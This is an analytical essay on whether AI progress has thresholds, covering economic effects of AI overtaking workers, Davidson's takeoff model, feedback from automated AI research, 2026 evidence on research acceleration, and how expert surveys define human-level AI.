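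Kwa and colleagues make a similar argument about their own scale, which fixes the required success rate. If an AI can complete every task that human experts can, whatever its length, at least 50 per cent of the time, its 50 per cent horizon is infinite too. They conclude that the trend would have to become faster than exponential before such a system arrived. But an AI can be better than people at every length and still have a finite horizon. The AI in the bottom row of the table has a horizon of 69 hours, because the people it beats fail more than half of all tasks longer than 59 hours.

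METR's horizon would become infinite only if the AI caught and repaired nearly all its serious mistakes. That would be the natural threshold in reliability described earlier, not only an effect of the scale. So far, the ability to recover seems to have improved gradually. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 cases, while o1, a year later, did so in 2 of 32.

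Direct evidence of an infinite horizon would be very hard to get. METR typically needs about four human attempts per task. Four attempts at a single 1,000-hour task would take 4,000 hours, more than all the human attempts used to estimate the original time horizon combined.

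## Whether overtaking human workers creates a jump in value

If a competition threshold exists, AI's value could jump as it overtakes people, much as a builder wins a whole contract by bidding slightly less than a rival. AI Impacts raised two objections to this argument, both about how quickly AI takes over the work. Workers differ in skill, so AI overtakes them at different times. AI's advantage also varies from task to task, so even one worker rarely loses all their work at once, unless an employer has to choose between the worker and the AI. It is also unclear how much anybody gains at the moment AI takes over.

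### Sales can jump when value does not

Suppose an accountant charges $100 for a report that is worth $200 to a client. An AI charges $10 for the same kind of report, and its quality rises a little every month. The client gains $100 from the accountant's report, so she switches once the AI's report is worth $110 to her, which is 55 per cent of the value of the accountant's. She then buys all her reports from the AI, having bought none from it before. But her gain is still $100, because she switches when the two reports are equally good bargains. If the AI's report is worth $112 a month later, she is $2 better off.

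The total value to the economy doesn't jump either. If the accountant finds other work worth $100, the total is $110 plus $100 minus the AI's cost of $10, or $200, which is what the original report was worth. If he finds no other work, the total falls to $100.

Value jumps only if something stops buyers from using a cheap AI while it is still slightly worse than a person. A licensing rule could do this by barring any report below the accountant's standard. The client would then have to wait until the AI's report is worth $200, at which point her gain would jump from $100 to $190. The same can happen with work that a single fault would ruin and in contests that only the better side wins.

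### How quickly AI passes a workforce

If workers' skill in an occupation is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and AI's skill rises by g a year, then AI gains one standard deviation every σ/g years. The 5th and 95th percentiles of workers are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so AI takes 3.29σ/g years to get from one to the other.

| σ/g | Years from 5th to 95th percentile | Workers passed in the busiest year |
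|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.3 | 38% |
| 3 | 10 | 13% |
| 10 | 33 | 4% |

AI improves at a constant rate in every row, yet in the top row it overtakes nearly a whole profession in a year. On the capability scale for human groups described earlier, AI takes nearly five years to go from the level of average people to that of top performers. If top performers are one person in a thousand, σ/g is about 1.6, and AI takes about five years to pass the middle 90 per cent of people.

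Occupations also differ in difficulty. If their average levels vary with a standard deviation τ, independently of the differences within each one, the spread across all workers is √(σ² + τ²). If σ/g is 0.3 and τ/g is 3, AI passes nearly everyone in any given occupation within about a year but takes ten years to pass nearly everyone in the economy. A narrow human range within each occupation could therefore produce a series of shocks to single professions without a jump in total output.

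Accountants may be an example of such a shock. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which Mercor, a company that builds AI tests with professionals, hired 12 junior accountants for four simplified tasks. Their accuracy ranged from 0 to about 90 per cent and averaged about 37 per cent. The best AI models passed that average in spring 2025. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, got all 20 of its attempts right in under 10 minutes each, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Despite the wide range among the accountants, AI went from below their average to above the best of them in about a year and a half. The sample was small, however, and the tasks were better defined than most accounting work.

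In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison for OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI's work with an expert's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, did at least as well as the expert in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74 per cent.

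These scores give a rough estimate of σ/g. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, won or tied 13.7 per cent of comparisons, according to Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar*. About 15 months later, the strongest version of GPT-5 won or tied just over 40 per cent. If each score is the share of experts that the model matches, AI gained 0.84 standard deviations in that time. At that rate σ/g is about 1.5, and AI again takes about five years to pass the middle 90 per cent of experts. The true crossing may be faster, because pairs of graders agreed only 71 per cent of the time. Random disagreement pushes every score towards 50 per cent, which makes experts look more varied relative to AI's progress than they are.

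### Jobs that need every skill

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory describes production in which one bad component spoils the whole product. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) applies the theory to automation by giving each task the score of its least automatable activity. It then scores each occupation by taking a weighted average of its task scores, which assumes that an employer can automate some tasks and keep people for the others.

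If the employer can't divide a job between the worker and AI, uneven AI skills delay the worker's replacement but make the jump in value larger when it happens. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and AI reaches the worker's level on one of them in each of the next ten years. The worker keeps the job for nine years. AI takes over in the tenth, after an average of four and a half years of improvement beyond the worker's level on each skill. If AI had reached the worker's level on every skill at once, at the average date, it would have replaced the worker after five and a half years, with no lead on any skill. Unevenness therefore delays the replacement by four and a half years, and the employer then gets four and a half years of AI progress in one step.

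AI's skills can be very uneven within one line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded without help 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 per cent when launching them and 25 per cent when writing code to run finished models. If a job consisted of one task of each kind and success on each were independent, an agent would complete the job about 7 per cent of the time.

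Investment banking looks like O-ring work. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports on a 2026 test with 100 tasks that each take a junior banker about five hours. Bankers drew up an average of 150 criteria per task. The best model, GPT-5.4, met more than half the criteria overall but met every critical one on only 2 per cent of tasks. The bankers considered none of the output from nine models ready to send to a client, but more than half said they would use it as a starting point.

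### How people and AI share a job

The bankers' willingness to build on imperfect work suggests that most jobs can be divided between AI and workers. Suppose a job has ten one-hour tasks, and AI takes over one each year at negligible cost while the worker does the rest. Output per hour of the worker's time rises by 11 per cent in the first year, has doubled by the fifth and is ten times its original level by the ninth. If the job couldn't be divided, output per hour would stay flat for those nine years and jump only once AI could do all ten tasks. Dividing the job makes the rise more gradual but still uneven, since the ninth task alone doubles output per hour, as much as the first five together.

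People can also use AI on tasks where it usually fails. Patwardhan and colleagues examined a routine in which an expert tries the model, checks its work and does the task herself if the result is poor. If the task takes her seven hours, checking takes one, and the model succeeds with probability *p*, she spends an average of 1 + 7(1 − *p*) hours. The model saves her time once *p* exceeds one seventh, or 14 per cent. If the model's share of wins and ties against experts approximates *p*, GPT-4o was already near that point in 2024. She saves a third of her time at 47.6 per cent and three fifths at 74 per cent. Her savings grow steadily, with no jump at 50 per cent, where the AI matches the expert.

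This calculation makes AI look somewhat better than it is. An hour is a guess based on how long the graders needed, and she may miss mistakes. GDPval's tasks also came with complete instructions, and models do worse with less context. Margondai and colleagues object that the most popular estimates of AI's cost advantage leave out the human work of specifying tasks and checking results.

Such overheads can bring back some of the jump. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models jobs as sequences of tasks in which each transfer between a person and an AI adds overhead. Suppose each task takes a person an hour, and each handover takes 80 minutes of explaining the work and checking the result, however many tasks it includes. Handing over one task would waste 20 minutes, so if AI can do only the second and fourth tasks in a sequence, the employer hands over neither. Once AI learns the third,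 the employer hands over all three together and saves an hour and 40 minutes, so one new skill leads to three tasks being automated. The paper also cites Gans and Goldfarb (2026), who find similar jumps in automation for another reason: workers who give up some tasks spend the time they save on the others.

People and AI can also go on sharing work for too long. Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than the stronger partner alone. Most of these experiments predate modern language models, so the finding may not carry over. But suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 per cent of cases correctly, an AI 90 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent, because the doctor sometimes overrules the AI when it is right. If the hospital then lets the AI decide alone, accuracy immediately rises by ten percentage points. The AI itself has not improved,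 so the timing of the jump depends on when the hospital or its regulator is willing to trust the AI.

### Contests

A client may accept a slightly worse report at a much lower price, but probably not a slightly worse lawyer in a case that could ruin her. In a lawsuit, an auction or a war, the value of skill depends on the opponent's skill, and the loser may get nothing.

The Elo system for rating chess players shows how much a small lead is worth. A player with a lead of *d* points has an expected score per game of

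1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points gives 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent. A single game therefore has no cliff at equality. Chess programs gained about 45 points a year, so one that was level with the champion would expect to score 56 per cent a year later.

A small gain in skill can produce a jump in value when many games decide one prize. If there are no draws, a player who wins 56 per cent of games has about a 90 per cent chance of winning most of a 101-game match. With a 100-point rating lead, the chance is over 99 per cent. A year of ordinary progress can therefore take a program from even odds to near-certain victory. A company defending its network against thousands of attempted intrusions is in a similar position, or a worse one if the attacker needs only one success.

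AI Impacts' objection about varied human skill is weakest for contests, where differences among workers do less to prevent a jump in value. An AI that trades better than 99 per cent of fund managers can still lose money if the remaining 1 per cent are on the other side of its trades. In the hardest contests, AI gains little until it reaches the very top of the human range, and then gains a great deal.

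But much of what the winner of a contest gains comes from the loser. If AI wins a patent case, the patent changes hands and the world is no richer. A jump of this kind raises one side's power far more than it raises total output, so it matters more for war and politics than for economic growth.

Rivals can also buy AI, and then an AI no longer competes against unaided humans. Based on the launch date in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had held the record on Epoch AI's capability index for eight days when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched it. An AI that beats every unaided person gives its owner a lasting advantage only if rivals can't get something nearly as good.

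Competition among AI companies has not been winner-takes-all so far. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from 16.6 to 44.8 per cent in the year to October 2026, while the share paying OpenAI stayed at 40.6 per cent.

### Davidson's automation model

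In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) used a model of the whole economy to forecast how long AI would take to go from "readily" performing 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counted AI as able to "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to use AI for it and could do so within a year.

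His best guess was that the last 80 per cent of tasks require 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as the first 20 per cent, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. If human investment alone raises effective compute tenfold every two years, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. A fuller treatment of investment lengthened this to about 12 years, and adding the effects of AI on research and the economy cut it to five. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, the median was 2.9 years, and 80 per cent of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

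Davidson's model has no jump at the human level, since AI takes over tasks one after another as compute grows. Takeoff in the model is short because compute grows quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimated more recently that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would cover Davidson's gap in four years even if AI did nothing to speed up its own development.

The model also allows for tasks that AI can't do. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, Davidson borrowed a standard formula from economics in which a number ρ measures how well one input can replace another. If half the work goes to AI and half to people, and their contributions are *A* and *H*, output is

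(½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Davidson set ρ to −0.5. If both contributions start at 1 and AI's grows tenfold, output rises only 2.3-fold. A hundredfold increase raises output 3.3-fold, and output can never exceed 4 while the human contribution stays the same. The human contribution limits output as in the weakest-link job, but less strictly. AI's gains in the work it already does add less and less to output, while each further task it takes over from people raises the limit.

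Some of Davidson's inputs now look dated. He guessed that investors would recognise AI's importance around 2034, but in the first nine months of 2026, capital spending by five technology companies already equalled 2.3 per cent of American output, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). But a later critique, *review report of davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, gives five arguments for longer timelines than his. His estimate of about three years is best read as an early calculation showing that takeoff can be short without any threshold. It depends heavily on the size of the compute gap, which is still a guess.

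### Adoption, output and employment in 2026

Davidson's model leaves out the delay between developing an AI and putting it to use, so it predicts what firms could automate rather than what they actually automate. He estimated that automating 1 per cent of cognitive tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output, and 20 per cent about $10 trillion. Understanding AI reports that revenue across the AI industry reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. If each dollar of revenue added a dollar of output, AI would have automated about 0.7 per cent of cognitive tasks. But revenue is a poor measure of added output, because buyers may gain much more than they pay, and some of the revenue is payments between AI companies.

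If revenue kept growing 4.2-fold a year, it would reach $10 trillion in a little over two years. Growth already shows signs of slowing. Since July 2026, the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic has barely risen. According to Freedom Bunker, their spending on AI tokens rose 42 per cent in July but only 1.5 per cent over August and September together. The number of tokens kept rising as prices fell. Competition was passing much of the benefit to buyers, and revenue figures don't capture that benefit.

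Firms that already use AI are giving it harder work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests to its most capable models rose 3.5-fold per business user between April and November 2026, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. Departments whose tasks improved more on GDPval also tended to shift more of their requests to these models, but the correlation was 0.34 across only 19 departments and could be due to chance. So far, there is little evidence that usage in a field jumps when AI passes a particular score on that field's tasks.

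Most of this use seems to depend on people. Ramp's economists reasoned that if AI worked on its own, its use would fall less at weekends than other business activity does. In the third quarter of 2026, Sundays accounted for 6.3 per cent of weekly AI use, close to the 6.5 per cent for card payments. The Sunday share of AI use had fallen from 9.8 per cent in late 2025, even though agents had improved over the year.

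The fall in that share casts doubt on the measure. AI that ran evenly through the week would do a seventh of its work, or 14.3 per cent, on Sundays. If the rest followed card payments, a Sunday share of 9.8 per cent would mean that about 42 per cent of AI use was autonomous in late 2025 and almost none a year later, which is hard to believe. Enthusiasts working at weekends probably made up more of the earlier customers. The newer figure is still evidence against widespread automation that runs without staff.

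AI has had only small effects on the whole economy so far. Barton describes its contribution to American productivity growth as slight, if it exists at all. In experiments, human work clearly shifts towards checking and oversight, but Margondai and colleagues find that this shift is barely visible in labour-market data.

One reason is that tests of AI cover little of what people do for a living. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations include a task covered by at least five questions in its collection of benchmarks. Results also depend on which professional tasks the testers choose. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that the best agent scores 75.5 per cent on multi-hour assignments in banking, law and consulting. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12 per cent on a harder set covering 11 fields, from chip design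 to law.

The small effects on productivity and jobs fit gradual replacement, but they would also fit a later jump. In the job with ten tasks, AI that does two of them raises output per hour by only 25 per cent, and if the job can't be divided, it doesn't raise output at all. Data on occupations where AI can already do nearly every task would help to distinguish between them. The hours that each job requires from people should fall year by year if people and AI share the work, but hold steady and then drop within a year or two if employers have to replace workers outright. National averages could easily hide such a drop, because a profession with 1 per cent of all workers could lose half its jobs while total employment fell by only half a per cent.

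## Feedback in AI research as a threshold of its own

AI research is one of the occupations that AI may take over, and automating it could speed up AI progress itself. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it applies its improvements to research. If these returns are large enough, progress could start accelerating on its own at some level of automation, even if intelligence has no natural threshold.

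### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The *multiplication factor* k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is 0.5, a hundred splits cause fifty more, then twenty-five, and the reaction fades after two hundred splits in total. For any k below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the starting number, which is ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. If k is above 1, each generation is larger than the last, and the reaction grows until something stops it.

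Adding uranium to a nuclear pile smoothly raises k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. When k passes 1, the chain reaction changes from fading to runaway, although no single nucleus behaves differently. This is the point behind Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and the first nuclear pile, in Chicago.

The real pile was less abrupt than the comparison suggests. When Enrico Fermi ran it in December 1942, its neutron multiplication factor was about 1.0006 and its power doubled roughly every two minutes. Fermi was also able to predict which layer of uranium and graphite would make the reaction sustain itself, because the neutron count rose more and more steeply as his team added layers.

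### When progress speeds itself up

To find the corresponding factor in AI research, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same ability. Let L be research input, the amount of useful work that goes into improving the software. Then

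dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) L^λ

The number β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. The number λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the speed of progress, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to L^λ A^(−β). Suppose AI does all the research, and research input rises in proportion to A because the same computers can run more or better AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1.

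If AI supplies only a share s of research input while human input stays fixed, L is proportional to A^s. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λs−β), and progress accelerates only if s is greater than 1/r. If r is 1.5, s must exceed about 67 per cent.

The product rs serves as the multiplication factor. A 1 per cent improvement in software raises research input by s per cent, which eventually raises software efficiency by a further rs per cent. The table shows the results when r = 1.5 (λ = 1, β = 2/3) and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

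| AI's share of research input | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.59 | 171 |
| 33% | 1.26 | 35 |
| 50% | 1.12 | 18 |
| 67% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 7 |
| 100% | 0.79 | 4.4 |

In the bottom row, all the doublings after the tenth would together take less than six months, so efficiency would in theory become infinite within that time. In the row for 50 per cent, progress keeps slowing. But the time taken by ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, falls smoothly from row to row, so people living through a rise in AI's share from 60 to 70 per cent would notice nothing special at 67 per cent.

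The table leaves out growth in human staff and computing power. If these keep growing at their usual rate, feedback speeds up progress even below the turning point, so a takeoff could be fast without ever becoming self-sustaining. Feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − rs). At rs = 0.5, AI improves twice as fast as it would without feedback, and at rs = 0.9, ten times as fast.

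In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year and that the total cognitive work of AI grows more than 500 times as fast. If AI starts out doing 1 per cent as much research as people do, and AI research grows 25-fold a year while human research grows 4 per cent, total research grows by 28 per cent in the first year and nearly sixfold in the second. Most of that growth could come from new chips and outside investment, so it doesn't depend on r being above 1.

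### Where the turning point lies

The turning point is not tied to human-level ability. If r is 3, AI needs to supply only a third of research input, which it might do while still unable to plan a project. If r is 1.2, it has to supply 83 per cent. If r is below 1, progress slows even when AI does all the research, however far it surpasses people.

The turning point also depends on what the AI costs to run. An AI that equals a good researcher but costs ten times as much would supply little of a company's research, while a much weaker AI could supply a lot if thousands of cheap copies handled the routine work. A company could therefore pass the turning point because chips became cheaper, even if its AI was no more intelligent. A natural threshold wouldn't move with the price of chips, so the turning point isn't one. It isn't a competition threshold either, because it doesn't require AI to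 beat anyone.

Companies that watch only for full automation of AI research may miss the feedback threshold. In a review published in May, METR (2026) faulted an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before AI can do all of it.

Runaway progress in AI research might also leave AI's other abilities behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI might become superhuman at making training runs cheaper while still handling a difficult client badly. However, they think a breakthrough in narrow research could improve broad abilities too, for instance by producing a method that lets models keep learning on the job.

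### Estimates of r

On a steady growth path, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues take both rates from earlier studies. They assume that research input triples every year, because staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They use an estimate that software efficiency also triples every year. So r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1, which is exactly on the boundary.

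They also cite other estimates of software progress, with very different values. The table changes only the software figure and keeps the same assumption about research input. *Pretraining* is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Estimate of software progress | Growth per year | r | Share AI must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | Never enough |
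| Pretraining, the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | Never enough |
| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3-fold | 1.0 | 100% |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 88% |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 48% |

Depending on which software estimate is used, a runaway is either impossible or needs AI to do only half the research. The estimates for all stages are more relevant, since companies now make many of their gains after pretraining, but they are also less certain because developers stopped publishing how much computing power they use. The figure for research input is also weak. If research input has only doubled each year, every r in the table rises by more than half.

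### Scarce computing power, harder ideas and stubborn tasks

In a 2026 paper, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others warn that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months. But they say that limited hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of automating everything could prevent this, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

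Hardware matters because AI researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on thinking and half on experiments, and each contributes in proportion to its cost. If the number of chips stays fixed, AI that does all the thinking still supplies only half the research input, so r has to exceed 2. If thinking and experiments can't easily replace each other, AI's share also shrinks as thinking becomes abundant.

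The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing power needed for a test model of a given ability, so researchers can run more experiments. If doubling A doubles the number of useful experiments, the feedback returns to full strength. This works only if results from small models carry over to large ones, and the slower progress on small models in the table suggests that many improvements help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which ability is min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. With T fixed, better software stops helping once A equals T.

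They also reply to their own example. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected more chips every year, and a company with fixed computing power would have reason to look for others. Attempts to measure how well thinking can replace experiments have been inconclusive, so this objection is unresolved.

β already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, so the growing difficulty is not a separate argument against a runaway. A runaway depends on whether extra research outpaces that difficulty. In most industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more researchers, but those industries could not use their products as researchers.

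An experiment by METR gives better evidence that present AI runs out of ideas quickly. Six AI models tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each further 1 per cent took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. The AI agents found some improvements more cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

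Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it clears them quickly, and a hundred more robots of the same height add nothing. A taller robot would find new apples, so the result applies more to running many copies of one model than to building a better one. The feedback loop requires both, but more copies are easier for companies to buy.

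Some research tasks may also be hard to automate and limit overall progress, much as one weak component can limit a whole mind. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that stage makes the run 1.8 times as efficient, and even an infinite improvement only doubles its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls because of the parts AI can't improve. The multiplication factor would rise above 1 and later fall back.

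The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about automation. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026. In both fields, persistence and wide knowledge uncover many easy gains. But a computer can often check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new design for a large model may require an expensive training run. His comparison fits tasks such as speeding up existing code better than it fits choosing what to build.

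Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad for the view that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. Thorstad combines several of the objections above, arguing that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up all the others and that physical resources run out. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess. He concludes that predicting an intelligence explosion requires much better evidence than its proponents have offered.

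His point about chess depends on the scale, since equal steps in a chess rating multiply a player's odds of winning. The feedback loop depends on how much research a better AI gets done, which a chess rating doesn't measure. He is right that nobody has shown acceleration could last through dozens of doublings, but a takeoff may not need that many. At r = 1.5 and full automation, ten doublings take less than five years, even if growth levels off afterward.

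### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure the current feedback loop. In Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the capabilities index, and they assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same. One point therefore corresponds to roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

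Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself, though they appear to be strengthening.

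The answer depends on how much one believes the staff and on the value of r. The table gives the multiplication factor for several possible gains in research productivity over those 16 points.

| True gain in research productivity | Factor if r = 1 | Factor if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1.6-fold | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. People judge their own productivity badly, and a programmer who works faster may still have to wait for experiments. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But if r is near the top of its range and the staff's estimate is right, the loop has already passed the threshold of 1. In a July research note, two of the paper's authors at METR (2026) called the calculation "very loose" and said they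 could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He estimates the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts the factor between 0.1 and 0.2. If r is 1, this corresponds to a true productivity gain of about 1.3- to 1.6-fold, so much of his disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues could be about how much AI actually helps.

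He points to OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average. Benchmark trends would put that 80 per cent task length at about four hours for OpenAI's best model of that period. The gap is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how well AI works alone. The lack of visible progress is weaker evidence, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the models, and the records stop before GPT-6 Astra's release in September.

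By Anthropic's own count, however, Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. InfoCom dates the first figure to March. "Led" means that people supervised only the general direction of the work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and Naam notes that the company recorded no research task that Claude completed with full autonomy.

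The rise from 1 to 26 per cent may partly reflect a scoring threshold. By August, Claude was collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of tasks. If it fell just short of leading many of them in spring and just passed that mark in summer, a modest improvement would have moved them all into the higher category. The 26 per cent also differs from the share s in the model, because it is a proportion of tasks, while s measures how much research input grows when AI improves. An AI could lead a quarter of all tasks and add little if those tasks required few resources.

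METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were before October 2025. This finding is more informative because it concerns the result of the research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

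A feedback factor of 0.5 would eventually double the pace, so a doubled pace does not show that the factor has passed 1. If AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up, the factor is about 0.4, within the range in the table above. But the pace probably needs a year or more to settle after the factor changes, so 0.4 may be too low for late 2026. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, both of which would make the speed-up look larger than it was.

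Anthropic's staff gave METR a far higher estimate in informal polls, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The company improves its models only twice as fast, and the gap between that and the staff's estimate is a good reason to discount the earlier fourfold figure as well.

It is harder to judge whether the factor will keep rising. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended withholding much of the evidence, saying that details of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi reports that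 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold could be well below the point at which acceleration sustains itself.

AI companies could narrow the uncertainty without revealing their methods by publishing the share of their research budget that they spend on running AI. By the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, the multiplication factor is roughly one to two times that share when r is 1. The loop would then sustain itself only once the share reached a threshold somewhere between half and all of the budget.

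No company has published the figure, but OpenAI has given hints. It said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would be $150,000 a year, which is probably well below the researcher's pay, and OpenAI also spends a great deal on experiments. If the median researcher is typical, AI labour was still far from half of OpenAI's research budget, but spending per researcher had roughly quadrupled since July.

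## How surveys and forecasts use the human level

Forecasts of takeoff require a date when AI will reach the human level, and most people take it from expert surveys or forecasting websites. These dates depend heavily on how the question describes the human level.

### Two nearly identical milestones

AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will overtake human workers. It asks some respondents when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks others when they expect full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both versions concern what will be feasible, whether or not employers adopt it.

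Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. But in every edition of the survey, researchers have forecast full automation decades after HLMI.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
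| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. About 10 per cent of the 19,874 invitations received a reply, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its invitation list.

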